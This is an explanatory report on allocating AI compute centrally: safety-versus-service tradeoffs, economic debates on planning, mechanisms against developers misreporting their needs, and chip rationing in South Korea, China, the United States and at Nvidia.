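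In the main case, when safety research gets its extra compute matters more than whether that compute comes from customers or capability research. Raising safety research to a constant 14.8% of compute by taking it from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using most of the safety compute early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service. The best such schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the middle of the capability scale. Early research protects against all the danger still to come, and customers lose less because there are fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. Cutting capability research as well would lower the chance by less than one more percentage point.

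Gan makes clear that these percentages illustrate a scenario. The 75% risk at full speed is the AI Futures Project's judgment. If that risk is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Gan also had to assume how productive safety research is, and chose a value at which a year's pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% also comes from the AI Futures Project, where it described capping each company's assessed risk rather than a pause.

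The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test where the danger continues afterwards, constant shares with the same loss of service leave a 99% chance of catastrophe. The developer in the model has no rivals that respond and no aims of its own, so it carries out the regulator's plan.

Who should give up compute also depends on the starting split. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, research should give some up regardless of what customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 suggest that its research share may be that high. If research starts with less than 42%, customers should give up compute in either case. A larger budget for lost services also favours cutting research, because each further unit taken from customers harms them more.

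The result depends just as much on how the planner values services to customers. Gan assumes that their value grows with the square root of their quantity (an exponent of 0.5), so four times as much service is worth twice as much. If the exponent is 0.75, customers should give up the compute even when they could never use the freed chips. If it is 0.25, capability research should contribute even when customers could use all the freed chips. Gan treats the exponent as a choice about how to value services, and notes that short-run estimates of demand for language models suggest an exponent close to zero.

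## Would developers tell the planner what they need?

A compute planner would have to get most of its figures, apart from the objective, from the developers. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a central authority could get the knowledge it needs, and whether people would report it honestly.

### Hayek's objection and Lange's answer

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not use its resources sensibly, because factories and machines would have no genuine prices if nobody could buy and sell them. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for each good, and the managers of state firms would expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of any good that ran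 short and lower the price of any good that piled up.

A board could do the same for compute. Suppose 100 million chip-hours are available next week and the board announces a price of $2 each. Developers ask for 130 million, so the board raises the price to $3. They now ask for only 90 million, and the board tries $2.70. No developer has to explain what it will do with the chips.

Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) was mainly a response to Lange and his ally Abba Lerner. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". People often can't put this knowledge into a report, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the centre. He had also objected that a board would change prices too seldom and set them for broad classes of goods.

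That last objection is fairly weak for compute, because a board would need prices for only a few dozen types of chip and could change them every hour. The small number of buyers is a bigger problem. Lange's managers treat the price as given, but a developer as large as OpenAI could lower the price of everything it bought by asking for less than it wanted.

### Does AI change the argument?

Lange came to think that computers had settled the matter. In an essay published after his death in 1965, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a more careful case that AI favours central control in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI can turn know-how that people once carried in their heads into data that a headquarters can copy, and that it lets the headquarters take in far more information at once.

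Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each in charge of one asset. If managers cannot pass on their knowledge, they should own the assets themselves, because ownership gives them more reason to invest effort. If they can pass it on, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when one owner coordinates the assets, α is the share of an asset's uncoordinated value that its manager could obtain without the headquarters, and K is the number of assets the headquarters can keep track of. With five developers and an α of 0.2, coordination would have to multiply the value of extra effort by more than 3.25 if the planner could keep track of two developers, but by more than 1.3 if it could keep track of all five. AI makes the condition easier to meet by raising K. Central ownership can also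 be better when the condition fails.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as easily move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. Much tacit knowledge is at headquarters, and a café owner with a good AI system might no longer need the franchise's forecasters. He also doubts that a model of a firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

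*AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, argues that some economic knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway, and people discovered that they wanted one. More data about existing preferences would not have helped a planner here.

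Both sides are partly right about compute. Developers already keep their job logs, code and experimental results in digital form, so the routine data a planner needs would be easier to transfer than a shopkeeper's feel for customers. But those records can't show the value of a new training method that nobody has tried. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may work better in periods of innovation and uncertainty, a description that fits AI research well.

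Their model, which explains when a headquarters would benefit from owning a manager's knowledge, also leaves out lying. A frontier developer could easily copy its experiment logs to a planner but might prefer to send a misleading selection.

### Three ways to mislead a planner

The simplest is to ask for too much. Suppose five developers each need 100 units of compute, only 400 are available, and the planner cuts every request by the same proportion:

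| Requests | An honest developer gets | An exaggerating developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| All five ask for 100 | 80 | – |
| One asks for 133, four for 100 | 75 | 100 |
| All five ask for 133 | – | 80 |

When everyone exaggerates, as American agencies did with wartime priority ratings, nobody gains, and the planner, who now believes that developers need 665 units instead of 500, may build data centres for projects that don't exist. Some wrong requests are honest mistakes. Kambatla, Yarlagadda and colleagues note in *UBIS* that users of shared clusters find it hard to predict what a job will need.

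Developers may also hide what they can do, because planners tend to turn this year's result into next year's target. Suppose a developer uses 300 units of compute to serve its customers and finds an algorithm that does the same work with 100. If it reports the improvement, the planner may cut its allotment to 100, so the developer has a reason to keep quiet and use the other 200 units for its own experiments.

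Soviet planners tried to get honest forecasts with a bonus formula that the American economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1976. In a compute version, the planner might pay a developer 2 points for each unit of service it promises, add 1 point for each unit above the promise, and take away 3 for each unit below it. A developer that knows it can deliver 120 units does best by saying so:

| Promise | Payment for the promise | Correction after delivering 120 | Total |
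|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | +20 | 220 |
| 120 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| 140 | 280 | −60 | 220 |

The formula works for a single year. If the planner later rewards only promises above the previous year's result, a developer that delivers an extra unit this year gains 2 points now but loses 2 points next year, so it has little reason to reveal what it can do.

A developer may also start a project too large for its compute allocation because it expects the planner to rescue it. Kornai called this the soft budget constraint, after seeing how socialist governments covered the losses of state firms. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and wants to start a training run that needs 130 and would yield 100 points. Other projects yield 1 point per unit, so the planner would refuse if the developer asked in advance. But if the developer starts anyway and uses up its 100 units, another 30 would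 finish the run and yield 100 points, compared with 30 points elsewhere. The planner then does best to provide them, and a developer that foresees this will start the run.

To prevent this, the planner would have to let the run fail and lose 70 points, so that other developers would believe its limits. A government that saw the developer as a strategic asset would find that hard to do.

### Sharing rules for computer clusters

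Universities and companies have long had to divide clusters of machines among users who want more than their share. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 presentation by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two real examples of users gaming the rules. One cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" tasks, the two stages of a common type of data processing. Users who found the map quota too low ran map tasks under the reduce quota. At a search company, users could have dedicated machines if they kept them busy, for example 80% of the time. To reach that figure, some ran loops that did nothing useful.

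A scheduler that maximises hardware use can also reward lying. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and two users run tasks that each need 1 processor and 2 GB. If one user falsely claims to need 2 processors per task, that user's tasks appear to use both resources fully, so the scheduler gives them priority. A linear program that maximised chip use would have the same weakness.

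DRF avoids this by equalising users' shares of their dominant resources. A user's dominant resource is the one of which it needs the largest fraction of the total. In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so its dominant resource is processors.

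If user 1 runs y tasks and user 2 runs z, their dominant shares are 2y/9 and z/3. Making these equal gives z = 2y/3. The tasks then use y + 3z = 3y processors, so the 9 processors allow y = 3 and z = 2:

| | Tasks | Processors | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 GB | 2/3 of the memory |
| User 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 GB | 2/3 of the processors |
| Unused | – | 0 | 4 GB | – |

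Suppose user 2 claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1. Its dominant resource is still processors, so it still gets 6 processors, enough for only two tasks, plus 2 GB of memory that it can't use. If it claims 9 GB per task, memory becomes its dominant resource, and it gets only enough processors for one task.

User 2 gains from the same lie in a market where each user starts with half of every resource and they trade at competitive prices. It gets 55% of the processors if it is honest, enough for 1.64 tasks, and 60% if it claims to need 2 GB per task, enough for 1.8. However, the market uses all the memory, whereas DRF leaves 4 GB idle.

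Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, proved that users who coordinate their lies cannot benefit as a group under DRF, which matters when there are only five frontier developers. They also showed that, with m resources, DRF can deliver as little as about 1/m of the best possible total benefit, where a user's benefit is the fraction of its dominant resource that it can use. For a planner dividing chips, memory, network capacity and power, the worst case is about a quarter. Any rule that makes honesty the best policy can do this badly, and so can any rule that guarantees each user at least the benefit of an equal split.

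All this assumes that users can run fractions of tasks. Parkes and colleagues proved that if users can run only whole tasks, no rule can be efficient, leave each user at least as well off as an equal split would, and prevent users from gaining by misreporting their needs. Large training runs are whole tasks, so a planner would have to give up one of these properties.

DRF also handles exaggerated requests simply, by ignoring how valuable each user's work is. Users report only what one task needs, and the planner sets their shares through equal or unequal weights. A developer with excellent projects gets no more than one with poor projects unless the planner gives it a higher weight, and developers would then lobby over the weights.

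Sadok, Campista and Costa later proposed a version of the rule that takes past allocations into account, and proved that participants still can't gain by misreporting their needs. This version might suit developers that need a large amount of compute every few months and little in between.

### When one resource can replace another

The proof that users can't gain by lying under DRF assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions. Such a user benefits from a lie only if the lie gets it more of every resource it uses, and DRF never allows that. But if user 2 could use extra memory, the 2 GB it gained by lying would be valuable. Many AI projects can use extra memory, for example to store results they would otherwise recalculate during training.

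Zahedi and Lee (2014), in *REF*, designed a rule for users who can substitute one resource for another. They assume Cobb-Douglas functions and test the rule on two parts of a processor chip, memory bandwidth (how fast data move) and cache (a small, fast store). In their example, 24 GB per second of bandwidth and 12 megabytes (MB) of cache are available. The performance of the two users depends on bandwidth x and cache y as follows:

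u₁ = x^0.6 × y^0.4 and u₂ = x^0.2 × y^0.8

The rule divides each resource in proportion to the exponents. User 1 gets 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or three-quarters, of the bandwidth, which is 18 GB per second. It also gets 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or a third, of the cache, which is 4 MB. User 2 gets the rest. Both do at least as well as they would with an equal split, and neither would prefer the other's allocation.

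But user 1 can do better by understating its need for bandwidth, because user 2 barely competes for it. If user 1 reports an exponent of 0.44 instead of 0.6, it gives up 1.5 GB per second of bandwidth and gains 0.9 MB of cache. Its performance rises by about 3%, and user 2's falls by about 5%. No efficient rule can prevent all such lies when users have Cobb-Douglas preferences. But Zahedi and Lee show that the advantage from lying shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows, and they find that a few dozen users are enough in practice to make it very small.

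Five frontier developers fall well short of that, but the loss may still be small. If user 1 shared the resources with four others whose exponents were 0.4 for bandwidth and 0.6 for cache, its best lie would improve its performance by about 0.2%. The rule makes each user's exponents add up to 1, so a user that claims to need more of one resource also claims to need less of the other. Users therefore have little to gain by lying about proportions, but the rule, like DRF, doesn't determine whose work deserves more compute overall.

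*Capturing Resource Tradeoffs in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation* describes another approach, in which each user lists several methods of doing the same task, each with its own mix of resources. This resembles entering several methods for one project in a linear program. The paper presents the approach as a first step. A developer could still leave some of its methods off the list.

### Google's internal auction

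A planner could learn how much developers value compute by charging them for it. Google tried this with its own engineering teams, as Stokely, Winget and colleagues reported in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009). Before that, it had set quotas by hand at fixed prices, which left some clusters crowded and others underused.

It gave each team a budget of internal money. Teams submitted bids such as "this much processing, memory and disk in cluster A or in cluster B, for at most this price", and could also sell capacity they already held. A program started from a reserve price for each resource, set higher in crowded clusters. It raised the price of any resource for which demand exceeded supply, recalculated the teams' demands, and repeated until no shortage remained. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few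 minutes.

Google ran six auctions over several months. Most bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell were for space in crowded ones. Several large teams sold their places in the most expensive clusters and moved, while others paid heavily to stay because moving would have meant re-engineering their software. The teams knew how easily they could move, which managers would have struggled to work out, and the prices gave them a reason to act on that knowledge.

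Teams also appear to have learned to predict prices well. Over the three auctions for which Stokely and colleagues give figures, the median gap between a winning bid's limit and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.09%. However, it is hard to tell from a bid just above the expected price how much more the team would have paid. Some teams began to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google redesigned its budgeting to discourage hoarding and overestimating. The engineers reported much better use of the clusters but gave no figure for the improvement.

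Management still made the most important decision in the auction, because it set the budget each team could bid with. A compute planner who gave developers vouchers would likewise have to decide how many each should get, and developers could exaggerate their needs to get more. If developers bid with their own money instead, the richest would tend to win.

Some users also dislike the uncertainty of auctions. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes auctions on two shared research networks, where the organisers added an option to buy immediately at a higher price. They also proposed a tax on savings to stop users from accumulating too much of the internal currency. Before starting a training run that could take months, a frontier developer would probably want the option to buy immediately, since losing an auction halfway through could be very expensive.

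### When a quota beats a price

Kornai and Lipták's planner sends out quotas, and Dantzig and Wolfe's sends out prices, but both keep adjusting them as replies come in. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which is better when the planner has to choose before it knows the true costs and benefits. A government that wanted to limit research on more capable AI would face the same choice between capping the compute that developers use for such research and charging them a fee per unit.

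Suppose the government expects the first unit of research compute to be worth 100 points to developers and each further unit to be worth 1 point less. It estimates that the 50th unit does 50 points of harm to everyone else. A cap of 50 units and a fee of 50 points per unit should then have the same effect. But suppose compute turns out to be worth 20 points more per unit than the government expected. Developers who pay the fee will use 70 units, while those under the cap will still use 50. Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the harm rises:

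| Extra harm from each further unit | Best amount of compute | Loss with the cap | Loss with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 4 points | 54 | 40 | 640 |
| Rises by 0.25 points | 66 | 160 | 10 |

With straight-line curves like these, the fee's average advantage over the cap is

σ²(b − s)/(2b²)

where σ² is the variance of the government's error about what compute is worth, b is how fast that value falls with each unit, and s is how fast the harm rises. The cap is better when s is greater than b.

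A quota therefore suits cases where using slightly too much compute does a lot of damage, which could be true of research close to a dangerous capability or a data centre close to the limit of its power supply. A quota also suits cases where developers' demand is very sensitive to price, because a small mistake in the fee would then greatly change how much they use. A fee suits everyday uses such as answering customers' requests, where one more chip-hour does about as much harm as the one before.

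When the only aim is to divide a fixed stock of chips, the planner can combine quotas with prices by giving out quotas and letting developers trade them. The total stays fixed, no chip has to stand idle because the planner set the price too high, and the planner can see from the trades what an extra chip-hour is worth to developers. With only five large traders, though, one might buy quotas mainly to keep them from a rival.

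### What auditors could check

Measurement could replace some of the developers' reports. Auditors could count chips, compare cloud bills with electricity use, and read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to machines. Counters on the chips could record how much arithmetic each chip does and how much data it exchanges. Auditors could then catch a developer that asked for 1,000 chips and left 300 idle.

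Auditors would find it harder to tell whether the work was useful. The search company's users kept their machines busy with empty loops, and a developer could do the same with unnecessary calculations. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites an estimate that GPU clusters typically achieve 45–55% of their theoretical speed, so low efficiency would not prove waste. Safety research and capability research can use the same kind of arithmetic, so auditors would need to see the code and the results as well as the chip's records.

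No meter can show what an untried idea is worth. Suppose a developer says that each of its experiments has a 10% chance of a breakthrough, when it privately believes the chance is 5%. If one experiment fails, the planner learns almost nothing, because the chance of failure was 90% on the first figure and 95% on the second. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence:

| Failures in a row | Probability if the developer told the truth | Probability if the real chance is 5% |
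|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% |

A developer can run thirty small experiments fairly quickly, but not thirty frontier training runs. The developer may not know the true chance either, so even an honest report may be unreliable.

The planner could hire experts to judge developers' ideas in advance, but developers would hesitate to reveal their best ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem with selling information: a buyer can't judge it without seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. The planner could instead fund a small trial of each idea and give more compute to those that work. This would fail for ideas that work only at large scale, and the planner would have to rely on developers to identify those.

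## What has happened where officials or suppliers already ration AI chips?

South Korea's government lends AI chips to chosen developers, China's government steers factory capacity to chosen chip designers, and the United States limits chip sales abroad through licences. Nvidia chooses among customers who want more than it can deliver, and every large developer divides its compute among its teams. None of them is known to use an input-output table or a linear program to set the shares. Korea's scheme is the closest of these to central allocation among developers, and the best documented.

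### South Korea's tournament

In June 2025 the Korean Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition to build a language model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign developer. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen consortia entered, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). In August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to test the teams about every six months, drop one each time until two were left, and give the dropped teams' resources to those still competing.

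Only three of the five teams borrowed GPUs at first. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected* reported that the other two, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, had won a separate bid to supply them. The government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from these two contestants and lent them to the other three. For data, it planned to spend about 10 billion won ($7 million) on datasets that all five teams could use, including records from the national archives and the patent office, and to provide another 20 billion won of broadcast video. Each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data.

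The ministry scored the models out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a panel of ten outside experts and 25 for users. In the first round, in January 2026, LG AI Research came top with 90.2 and NC AI came last. Eliminating NC AI should have left four teams, but the ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud for using Chinese company Alibaba's image and audio components without training their weights from scratch. According to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the ministry reasoned that teams could use open-source tools and even start from an existing open model, but had to reset its weights and train them again on data they had secured themselves. Kan and colleagues object that the ministry decided what teams could borrow only after they had submitted their models.

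The ministry then offered the empty place to any qualified company. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, a large internet company that had missed the first selection, all declined. The industry's reasons, according to the Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026), were that a newcomer would face rivals with months of state support and that taking part would tie up staff the company needed for its own plans. Small firms had more to gain, because even a temporary loan of GPUs was rare in Korea. The place went to one of them, Motif Technologies, which has fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million.

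### Why the best-scoring model lost

Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks. That put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*. In August 2026 the ministry eliminated it. Motif's own scores appear in Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Will the Third Foundation Model Evaluation Go Blind?*, a Korean-language article, and the ministry published the averages for all four teams, so the average of the other three can be worked out:

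| | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Total (rounded) | 100 | 65.8 | 69.9 |

Without the user test, Motif would have scored 51.7 points out of 75, and the other teams would have averaged 51.2. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* called the user test the deciding factor. Ahn's (2026) *120 Billion Won of GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams* reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the gaps were too small for any one category to have been decisive. The scores support Money Today's account, but the ministry has not published the other teams' individual scores, so Motif might still have come last without the user test.

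The test that hurt Motif's result most was also one of the easiest to bias. The 49 specialists and 185 members of the public who took part knew which company had made each model, and three of the four were backed by better-known firms or had been in the contest longer. The ministry chose not to hide the names because users can often identify a model from its answers.

A planner who gave benchmarks more weight would create a different problem by encouraging developers to chase high scores. *How Should the Third Evaluation Work?* (Seo, 2026) quotes Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, who wants a global index like Artificial Analysis's to count for no more than 20–30% of the score. The index already counted for 25 points. Lee argues that with a higher weight, Korea would be spending its national budget to climb a foreign leaderboard. Soviet mills had the same kind of incentive to make thick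 tubes, because the plan measured their output in tonnes.

Government support in the first half of 2026 came to about 768 Nvidia B200s per team, yet the four models' scores on the index ranged from somewhere above 31 to 47. A planner who used a fixed recipe to predict quality from the state's loan of chips would have expected four similar models. Some teams may have used extra hardware of their own, but that would make Motif's lead harder to explain by compute. Kan and colleagues put the entire compute cost of Motif's model, including experiments, at about $15 million.

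After the cut, the ministry raised its support for each of the three remaining teams from 768 B200s to about 1,000. The total fell slightly, from 3,072 to about 3,000, so the increase came almost entirely from Motif's share. Ryu ruled out any special support for Motif, though it can apply to other programmes.

### From sharing to concentrating

On the day of the August results, the ministry was already questioning its own design. It estimated that meeting the 95% target required a score above 57 on the index, and Motif had fallen ten points short. Ryu explained the ministry's thinking in an October interview, which Ahn (2026) published as *Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung: "The Foundation Model Project Will Continue"*. Officials had asked companies and experts whether Korea could catch up by dividing resources among competitors and giving each of them more GPUs. They agreed that Korea would have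 to concentrate its resources instead.

The ministry's 2027 budget plan includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, according to *Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year* (Seo, 2026). If one developer received all 10,000 GPUs, it would have ten times as many as each team has now, and the newer chips are also faster. Merging the three teams' shares would multiply the number of GPUs by 3, and buying more chips would multiply it by a further 3.3.

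Concentrating the three teams' GPUs would have achieved little by itself, because together they come to about half a percent of the compute Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in December 2025, even if each B200 counts as three H100s. Ryu accepts that matching the richest American companies is unrealistic, and aims to come close to the best Chinese open models.

The ministry had first considered giving this larger programme to the competition's two eventual winners. *Bae Kyung-hoon: "Frontier AI Was Not the President's Order"* (Seo, 2026) reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that lending a company more than 10,000 GPUs, unlike lending it 1,000, might look like favouritism. The ministry therefore decided to hold an open call and to invest in the winner instead of giving it a grant. Bae was answering Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, who had warned that a company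 with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could amount to a monopoly privilege.

The two programmes overlap. The ministry planned to open the new call in December 2026, as soon as parliament approved the budget, but the old competition is not due to name its two winners until February 2027. In Lee Na-yeon's (2026) *Government to Open 4.7 Trillion Won "Frontier AI" Call in December*, an expert who had judged the competition complained that companies were bound to be confused. Ryu has said that the winners' expectations deserve some regard but must not distort the allocation.

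A planner who keeps every promise cannot move chips when circumstances change. But companies commit staff and money based on those promises, and after a few broken ones they would have reason to stay away, as Naver Cloud and Kakao did in January. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes a further objection from Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University. If the new programme produces a better model, he argues, companies and public bodies will use that one, and there will be little point in continuing the old project.

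The ministry is also trying to make its measurements fairer. In November the agency that runs its tests sought to rent GPUs for a trial of blind evaluation, and barred clouds run by the contestants or their affiliates. Kim (2026) reports in *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into AI* that by early December companies and academics were asking the state to become an early buyer of Korean AI as well as paying for its development.

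Developers outside the competition can get state chips another way. The government paid about 1.46 trillion won for some 13,000 GPUs that three cloud companies operate, and more than 10,000 of these are for public projects. Universities and companies will apply through a website, and officials will rank their proposals, according to OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Operators are to reassign idle chips. That should reduce waste, but it also gives users a reason to make their chips look busy, as the search company's users did by running empty loops.

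### China's queue for factory capacity

Chinese officials intervene earlier in the supply chain. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun to influence who gets the output of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and were giving Huawei priority, according to a summary in the Asia Business Daily's *China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* (2025). Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand* adds that central and local governments help determine how much capacity each chip designer receives. Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Sugon, and then smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the government has not published the quantities or its reasons for the order.

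The officials here ration manufacturing capacity among chip designers, so their decisions affect AI developers only through the designers. A developer whose software runs well on Huawei's chips benefits from the ranking, while one that relies on MetaX's has to wait or switch. Low-ranked designers also have few alternatives, because American restrictions have pushed many that used to order from TSMC or Samsung towards Chinese factories.

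In response to the shortage, Chinese developers competed for the available domestic chips, and some smuggled in Nvidia's. The Wall Street Journal saw contracts for more than 16 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which suppliers had shipped as small components for reassembly in China. Other developers wired together thousands of weaker chips. This used much more power, and several local governments began subsidising their electricity bills. In linear-programming terms, these developers were substituting relatively plentiful power for scarce chips.

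Chinese officials deliberately made the shortage worse. In September 2025 they told technology companies to stop ordering the slower chips that Nvidia had made for China, and in November they reportedly required new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. This leaves developers with less compute now but guarantees customers for Chinese chip designers and factories. A plan to maximise this year's AI output would not include such restrictions, but a plan that also aimed for independence by 2030 might.

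At least one chip designer other than Huawei has done well despite the policy. Cambricon's revenue has grown very rapidly since late 2024, and it reported its first annual profit. Nvidia's chips were hard to get, so there was enough demand for several suppliers. These results don't show how Cambricon would have done with Huawei's priority at SMIC, or whether China would have had more compute if SMIC had sold to the highest bidder.

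The officials may also be rationing the wrong component. Nikkei Asia's sources call advanced chip production the key bottleneck, but the estimates by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues described earlier suggest it is memory. If the estimates are right, giving Huawei more of SMIC's capacity would add few accelerators unless Huawei also gets more memory. The two views may be partly compatible, since SMIC's advanced lines also make Huawei's phone processors and have problems with quality as well as quantity. A material balance with a row for each component would show which is scarcer. There is no public sign that officials use one for AI chips.

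As a longer-term answer, China aims to raise its output of relatively advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, although American controls on chipmaking equipment make that uncertain. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress says even a fivefold increase might not meet demand.

### American licences

The United States limits what chips foreigners can buy and leaves the rest to the companies, without dividing chips among its own developers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department created a way to sell China Nvidia's H200, an accelerator one generation behind the Blackwell series. Sales to China may not exceed 50% of the amount sold in the United States, and the government takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

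An exporter also has to show that its sales will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists this condition alongside customer screening in China and independent testing of the chips in the United States. In linear programming terms, the exports may use only resources with a shadow price of zero. That standard is hard to meet once memory makers have sold out, as they had by May 2026, because a memory stack used in an H200 for China could likely have gone into another accelerator. Testing an exporter's claim properly would take an input-output table of the kind described earlier, with separate rows for memory, packaging and logic.

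How strict a 50% cap is depends on what officials count. Suppose American customers buy a million newer chips, each of which performs as many operations per second as 2.5 H200s and contains eight memory stacks. An H200 has six. The same cap then allows very different exports:

| What the cap counts | H200s allowed | Share of American customers' operations | Memory stacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 | 20% | 3.0 million |
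| Memory stacks | 667,000 | 27% | 4.0 million |
| Operations per second | 1,250,000 | 50% | 7.5 million |

Counting chips treats an old accelerator as equal to a new one, so most comparisons of compute use performance instead. But performance doesn't measure the components used to make the chips. In the last row, Chinese buyers get half as much computing power as American buyers but use almost as much memory, 7.5 million stacks against 8 million. The 7.5 million stacks would have been enough for another 937,500 of the newer chips. A government would count operations if it wanted to limit Chinese computing power, but would count the scarcest component if it wanted to protect American supply.

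Measuring chips by peak performance also leaves out differences that matter to developers. The H200 and the H100 count as equal in H100-equivalents, but the H200's extra memory makes it more useful for running large models. A limit on the performance of each chip also does little to stop a buyer with enough electricity from connecting several thousand weaker ones. Sellers respond to such limits by designing products that fit under them, as Nvidia did with its slower chips for China.

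An American licence does not guarantee a sale either. Chinese authorities were drafting their own rules on who could buy H200s, so a Chinese developer might need permission from both governments. The American government wants to limit how much computing power China obtains, while the Chinese government wants to protect its chip designers from competition with Nvidia.

The controls have also had gaps. According to a July 2026 policy brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the Commerce Department's handling of the controls, the department acknowledged in May that suspending an earlier rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year (FDD, 2026). Companies can also avoid import limits by using chips that stay abroad. Export licences apply to hardware, but a developer in Shanghai can train a model on machines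 in Malaysia.

On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule to close this gap. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule aims to stop companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, from training advanced models on American chips in other firms' data centres. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences, so the effects will not be visible before February 2027.

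The new rule moves the controls from chips towards computing time, which is what developers need, but it also makes enforcement harder. Customs officers can inspect shipments of chips, but only the data centre's operator knows who is using them at any given time, and the operator earns money from the customers it is supposed to check.

### How Nvidia chooses its customers

Nvidia has a reason not to rely on price alone to reduce demand for its chips to what it can supply. Kan and colleagues argue that selling access to frontier models is the most profitable use of additional compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid almost everyone. If the trend continued, Nvidia would have only two major customers, or seven including the large cloud companies. All seven except SpaceX are trying to develop their own chips.

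Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips. Its biggest customers would buy them all at 50 each, while smaller customers can pay only 40. Reserving 20 chips for the smaller customers costs Nvidia 200 in revenue, or 10 per reserved chip. This is the shadow price of the reservation, like that of the guaranteed minimum for the less valuable project in the earlier linear program. Nvidia should accept the loss if having more independent customers in five years is worth more than 10 per reserved chip today.

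Nvidia can also help smaller customers pay for chips. It signed an agreement for more than a gigawatt of compute with Thinking Machines, an American AI start-up, and provided some of the funding. It also has a preliminary $500 billion agreement with large investors to treat its data centres as an asset they can finance, which would let start-ups obtain chips with pension and insurance money. Governments are another source of demand. In Korea, SK Group has committed to 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin systems and Naver to 200 megawatts.

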